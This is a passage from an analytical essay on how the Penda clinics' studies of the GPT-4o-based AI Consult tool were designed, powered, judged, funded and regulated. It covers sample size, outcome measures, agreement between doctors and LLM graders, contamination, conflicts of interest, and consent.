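Assuming that treatment failures would halve was bold. An alert can prevent a failure only if the officer has made an error, the tool catches it, the officer acts on the alert, and the correction changes what happens to the patient within two weeks. Some failures involve no error, since an illness can get worse despite correct treatment. In the first study, Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool. Even if errors caused every treatment failure, and failures fell as much as errors did, the rate would fall only to 1.68% (last row of the table).

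Agweyu and colleagues could not have used that result when they planned the trial, because PATH had published its summary of the trial's aims in March, before the first study ended on April 18, 2025.

The biostatistician Frank Harrell argues more generally, in *Questions We Forget To Ask When Designing an RCT* (2026), that many trials are futile because researchers choose a sample size to detect an effect larger than the smallest one that would matter to patients. For a tool as cheap as AI Consult, the smallest effect that matters is tiny. Computing costs $0.04 per patient, so if the tool prevented one failure in every 1,000 patients, each prevented failure would cost $40, which many clinics would consider good value. But detecting that effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.9%, would take about half a million patients per group, more than any realistic trial could enrol.

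*Lessons for assessing power and feasibility from studies of health care delivery*, from J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, advises researchers to consider in advance whether a null result would be informative. This trial's null result was somewhat informative. The main analysis is compatible with odds of failure up to 45% lower with the tool, so it narrowly excludes a halving of the odds. But the researchers' separate estimate of the absolute effect extends to 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a reduction of well over half from the control group's 20 per 1,000. Their conclusion that any benefit is "probably modest" is reasonable, but the trial does not firmly rule out a large one.

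### The 139,000 patients that nobody enrolled

Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The figure follows a remark in NPR's article about how rare treatment failures are. If it refers to treatment failures, a trial with 139,000 patients could detect a fall as small as about 13%, under the original trial's assumptions about clustering and losses.

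The figure may instead refer to hospital admissions and deaths. PATH hired two outside academics, Jishnu Das and S. Watson, to calculate how many patients the trial would need to measure these outcomes, and in July 2025 they put the number at more than 100,000. This is plausible, since only 17 of the 4,654 control patients (0.37%) died or were hospitalised. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate would take about 120,000 patients, even without allowing for clustering.

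The decision not to extend the trial is easy to defend if the alternative was enrolling 139,000 patients. The researchers had enrolled 9,691 in 12 weeks, so at that pace they would have needed more than three years, by which time GPT-4o would have been long out of date. Agweyu and colleagues discuss only this larger extension, but a smaller one might have been feasible. About 36,000 patients, or ten months of enrolment, would have been enough to detect a one-quarter fall in treatment failure.

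### What to measure when a tool does everything

AI Consult comments on coughs, pregnancies, rashes and blood pressure. Agweyu and colleagues write that it is still unclear which main outcome suits such a general tool in a field as broad as primary care. An outcome specific to one disease would leave out most of the tool's work. Only 5% of the trial's patients had a cardiovascular diagnosis, for example, so measuring blood pressure control would have missed any benefit to the others. Deaths and hospital admissions matter whatever the illness, but they are too rare to serve as the main outcome.

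Treatment failure was a compromise as an outcome measure. One of its weaknesses is that it gives every event the same weight, so a return visit for a lingering cough counts as much as a death.

Second, it depends on what patients report. The definition includes inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses, but only 2% of patients counted as failures, whereas doctors in the first study found inappropriate medicines in more than half of visits. The expert panel evidently judged problems that emerged during follow-up and did not check every prescription. Antibiotic resistance, which builds up gradually from unnecessary prescriptions, would not appear within 14 days, and patients are unlikely to report it.

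Third, good care can increase the number of recorded failures. A careful officer tells a patient to come back if the fever has not gone in three days, and a patient who returns with unresolved symptoms meets part of the definition of failure. In the first study, clinicians with the tool were less likely to leave out a follow-up plan, so this effect could have hidden some of the tool's benefit in the trial.

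One remedy is to rank patients' results from full recovery to death and compare the whole range. Penda's staff already collect similar data by phone, asking patients whether they feel much better, a bit better, about the same, a bit worse or much worse. Korom and colleagues reduced these five answers to two, "feeling better" and "not feeling better", so their analysis would not have shown whether the tool helped patients feel much better instead of a bit better. Using all five answers would draw information from every patient instead of only the few who did not improve.

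Agweyu and colleagues respond that better notes and decisions may eventually improve health if, as usually assumed, good care leads to good outcomes. That is possible, but the trial found little change in decisions for specific conditions such as malnutrition and high blood pressure. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests to check whether the plan matched the patient's illness. This needs far fewer patients than counting deaths, but only works for illnesses that a simple test can confirm.

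PATH also said in its summary that it would examine whether the LLM changed health workers' decisions to refer patients for more advanced care, but the published article gives referral rates only for malnourished children sent to a nutritionist. Overall referral rates would have been useful, because if the tool made officers more cautious, they could send many more people to crowded hospitals.

### Judges who read the notes

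Abaluck and colleagues criticize chart review, including the review in the first Penda study, because it mainly tests whether a record is internally consistent. A clinician might fail to notice that a child is breathing fast, write "cough, no danger signs" and prescribe cough syrup. The note makes sense, so a doctor who reads it will probably approve. After their own two groups of physicians reached different verdicts, Abaluck and colleagues concluded that there is a gap between chart-based reviews and what matters in real clinics.

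Their alternative, in which a physician examines the patient and judges the plan, has its own weakness. The health worker sometimes missed facts that the physician learned, so some errors came from missing information rather than poor reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this probably inflated the error rate, but argue that it could not bias the comparison, since the worker had the same information before and after the LLM's advice. That is true of the comparison they set out to make, but the share of plans with at least one error can still understate an improvement. If a plan had two errors, one of them due to a symptom the worker never heard about, and the LLM's advice corrected the other, the plan would still count as wrong.

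The doctors in the first Penda study also often disagreed with one another. Two doctors independently rated each of 1,387 visits. To measure agreement on whether a visit contained an error, Korom and colleagues used kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.26 for history-taking, 0.29 for tests, 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, values conventionally described as only "fair". The doctors found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits, so a kappa of 0.23 means that two doctors agreed about two thirds of the time, compared with about 57% expected by chance.

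Poor agreement between judges can make a tool's benefit look smaller than it is, because random mistakes usually hide part of a real difference. Suppose that clinicians actually make errors in 30% of visits without a tool and 24% with it, and that the judges misclassify one visit in five at random. They would record 38.0% and 34.4%, so a true difference of 6 percentage points would appear as 3.6. A more serious danger is a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer notes. Adding more judges reduces random mistakes but not a shared bias.

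Only 29 of the 108 doctors came from Kenya. The researchers told the doctors which resources the clinics had and trained them with example ratings, which should have helped, but doctors who have never worked in Nairobi may still mark a sensible local compromise as an error. In the randomized trial, all six judges were Kenyan family physicians.

The people who receive the advice could also judge it. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2025) describes a study in Lagos in which 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions, and both clinicians and members of the public rated the answers. Patients can judge better than doctors whether an answer is clear to them, but they may be unable to tell whether it is medically correct.

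### LLMs as graders

Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the notes, using the same instructions as the doctors. The models agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other. For history-taking, the models' scores were within one point of a doctor's in 87% of cases, while two doctors' scores were that close in 78%. The researchers suggest that LLM ratings, once checked against doctors' ratings on some of the cases, could make studies like theirs cheaper and larger.

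But the models also found larger effects on most measures:

| Reduction in errors with the tool | Doctors (95% interval) | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5% | 19.1% |

For history-taking and treatment, both models' estimates are above the doctors' interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Korom and colleagues suspect Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, because clinicians had already revised their notes to satisfy an LLM.

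A model whose scores agree well with doctors' overall could still score notes influenced by an LLM slightly too highly. Researchers could test for this by comparing the models' scores with the doctors' separately for clinicians with and without the tool. If the models gave higher scores than the doctors only to notes from clinicians with the tool, their ratings would be biased. Using a grading model from a different company would also be a useful check, though models from different companies may all score fuller notes more highly.

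Agreement within one point is also a lenient test. On a five-point scale, a grader that gave every note a 3 would be within one point of any doctor who gave a 2, 3 or 4. The models' advantage was small in judging whether a history contained an error, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.31 compared with 0.26 for pairs of doctors.

### Two groups in the same clinics

In both Penda studies, clinicians with and without the tool shared clinics, so the control group may have picked up practices their colleagues learned from the alerts. In the survey after the first study, one clinician reported an improvement in notes that "has had a ripple effect on non users of AI". Agweyu and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of the later trial. They add that officers worked alone in their consulting rooms and that the tool required a login, which would have limited this spillover, though a configuration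 error exposed 45 control visits to the tool.

Penda had too few clinics to randomize by clinic, the obvious alternative. The design effect equals 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With about 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies a ρ of about 0.0056.

A trial arm with *k* clusters provides no more information than *k* ÷ ρ independent patients, however many it enrolls, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. If patients of the same clinic were as alike as patients of the same officer, eight clinics per arm would give a limit of about 1,400, well short of the 2,300 needed to detect even a halving of failures. They may be less alike, which would raise the limit, but the trial would still have had little precision, so it was probably worth accepting some contamination.

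The later trial could have reduced the imbalance between clinics, however, by randomly splitting the clinicians at each clinic in half, as Penda did in the first study. The groups in that study still differed, because clinicians also work at other clinics and some had left before it began. Clinics along the Thika Road corridor accounted for 43% of the visits with the tool and 34% of those without it, a much smaller imbalance than at the Zimmerman clinic in the later trial.

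The trial's "intention to treat" analysis also left out the 560 patients who had seen more than one officer. If treatment had failed in one in ten of them, the trial would have had 56 failures on top of the 196 it counted, enough to move the estimate in either direction.

A stricter analysis would keep every patient in the group of the first officer they saw. The trial's "per-protocol" analysis is a weak check because it differs from the main one by only 33 patients.

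### Who paid and who did the analysis

OpenAI funded the first study, took part in its analysis, helped to write the paper and chose the 108 doctors who rated the notes. Of the paper's 18 authors, ten worked for Penda, which built the tool, seven for OpenAI, which supplied its model, and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI described the partnership as part of an effort to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them, which gives the company an interest in a positive result.

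Several features of the study reduce the risk of bias. The doctors did not know which notes came from clinicians with the tool, or that the study concerned AI. Korom and colleagues also published unfavorable findings, including the longer visits, the lack of a clear benefit in patients' own reports and both deaths. These precautions do not fully replace an independent analysis, because the people who design a study also decide what counts as an error, which period is the main one and which results to present first.

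The randomized trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had supported only the tool's development. Agweyu and colleagues state that Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered support. Research assistants from outside Penda made the follow-up calls, and statisticians in Kenya and at the University of Birmingham did the analysis.

Two of Penda's staff helped to extract and manage the data, and one of them, Robert Korom, holds stock options in the company. PATH, the trial's sponsor, also has an interest that does not appear in a list of payments. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Until the researchers release their data, outsiders who want to repeat the analysis need approval from PATH's research office and the Kenyan ethics committee that approved the trial.

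The researchers plainly reported the tool's unfavorable result on treatment failure, but the University of Birmingham's announcement was more positive. The university put the improvement in clinicians' decisions, a secondary result based on notes, in the headline and mentioned the lack of a significant difference for patients in the line below.

The studies in this field also share funders and people, so the evidence comes from a smaller group than the number of papers suggests. The same Gates Foundation grant paid for the randomized trial and for the comparison of LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on written cases, and the foundation also supported the Kano study. These ties need not bias any single result, and the Kano results were among the least favorable.

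### One city, two weeks and an old model

Penda's 16 clinics are all private and in or near Nairobi. In their safety study, Agweyu and colleagues describe Penda's clinicians as having regular training, a reliable digital system, fairly complete supplies, and access to laboratories and imaging. They argue that these conditions let the clinicians act on the tool's advice, and that results will differ where the conditions are missing. In the first study, insurance covered more than half of the visits, a share few rural public clinics could match. Researchers elsewhere have reported that poor internet connections and weak digital skills made AI tools less useful.

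A tool might help more where care is worse, as Agweyu and colleagues expect, but medicine shortages could cancel that benefit. Only a trial in such clinics can show which effect is larger, and researchers rarely run trials there. According to Mash (2024), in *Strengthening clinical trials in African primary care*, experimental studies made up only 8% of the research in Africa's two leading family practice journals, and most of those were not randomized. Compared with that research, a trial with 103 randomized officers is unusually strong evidence, though its setting is narrow. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, praised it to NPR for going beyond simulated tests.

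Two weeks of follow-up was too short for chronic diseases. Over a year, though, the researchers would lose many more than the 1% of patients they lost in two weeks, because patients move, change phone numbers and visit other clinics.

The trial's version of GPT-4o was also out of date by the time the results appeared in June 2026, almost a year after enrollment ended. Agweyu and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as a benchmark for that moment. Researchers could avoid starting again with each new model by running a continuous trial, in which new versions replace old ones and some clinicians always work without the tool. But withholding the tool from those clinicians for years becomes harder to justify if most people believe it works.

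### Regulation and consent

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board had judged AI Consult to be outside its remit, so the researchers did not apply for the local equivalent of an exemption to test an unapproved device. Regulators designed much of their system for products with one stated purpose, such as software that detects tuberculosis on an X-ray. An LLM that comments on any illness fits that system poorly, and AI Consult also leaves every decision to the clinician.

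An ethics committee, the national research commission and the two county governments approved the trial, and an independent safety board monitored it. The first study also had approval from the health ministry and the Digital Health Agency. But these bodies decide whether a study may go ahead, and none of them is responsible for checking the tool after the study ends, when a clinic changes the prompts or a company replaces the model.

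Nicholas Okumu, an orthopedic surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that new AI systems could give bad advice that leads to grave errors. He said that even approved AI can cause harm, so oversight "has to stay active". Continued checks are more important for AI Consult because it had not gone through device approval.

Consent was weaker in the first study than in the trial. Korom and colleagues relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on de-identified data. In about 78% of eligible visits, the patient had agreed to it. The ethics committee did not require separate consent because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and the researchers used only routine data. Clinicians, by contrast, gave written consent to answer an anonymous survey. In the trial, patients gave written consent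 after learning that an AI tool might assist their clinician, and only about 3% of those eligible declined. The low refusal rate suggests that asking patients for specific consent would have been practical in the first study too.

The silent alerts in the first study's control group raised a further ethical problem, since one patient in that group, the young adult with chest pain, died after several of them. Penda had a reasonable case for the design, since nobody yet knew whether the alerts helped, and the tool produced over 8,000 replies a day across both groups, too many for staff to check as they arrived. But a study can set a rule in advance for the most dangerous cases, such as showing an alert to any clinician when a patient's oxygen level is very low, though this would slightly reduce the difference between the groups. The later trial avoided the problem by switching the tool off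 for the control group, so the researchers could not see what it would have advised.

Control over patients' data is another concern. Ahmed (2026), in *Large language models for clinical trials in the Global South*, discusses data control and fairness as ethical problems when researchers use LLMs to help run trials in poorer countries. The same problems arise when a trial tests an LLM. Penda trains its clinicians not to type names or phone numbers into their notes, but its data team found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes, which it removed before sharing the research data with OpenAI. The live tool, however, sends notes to OpenAI's model during the visit, before anyone has checked them for identifiers, so a few identifiers may have left the clinic.
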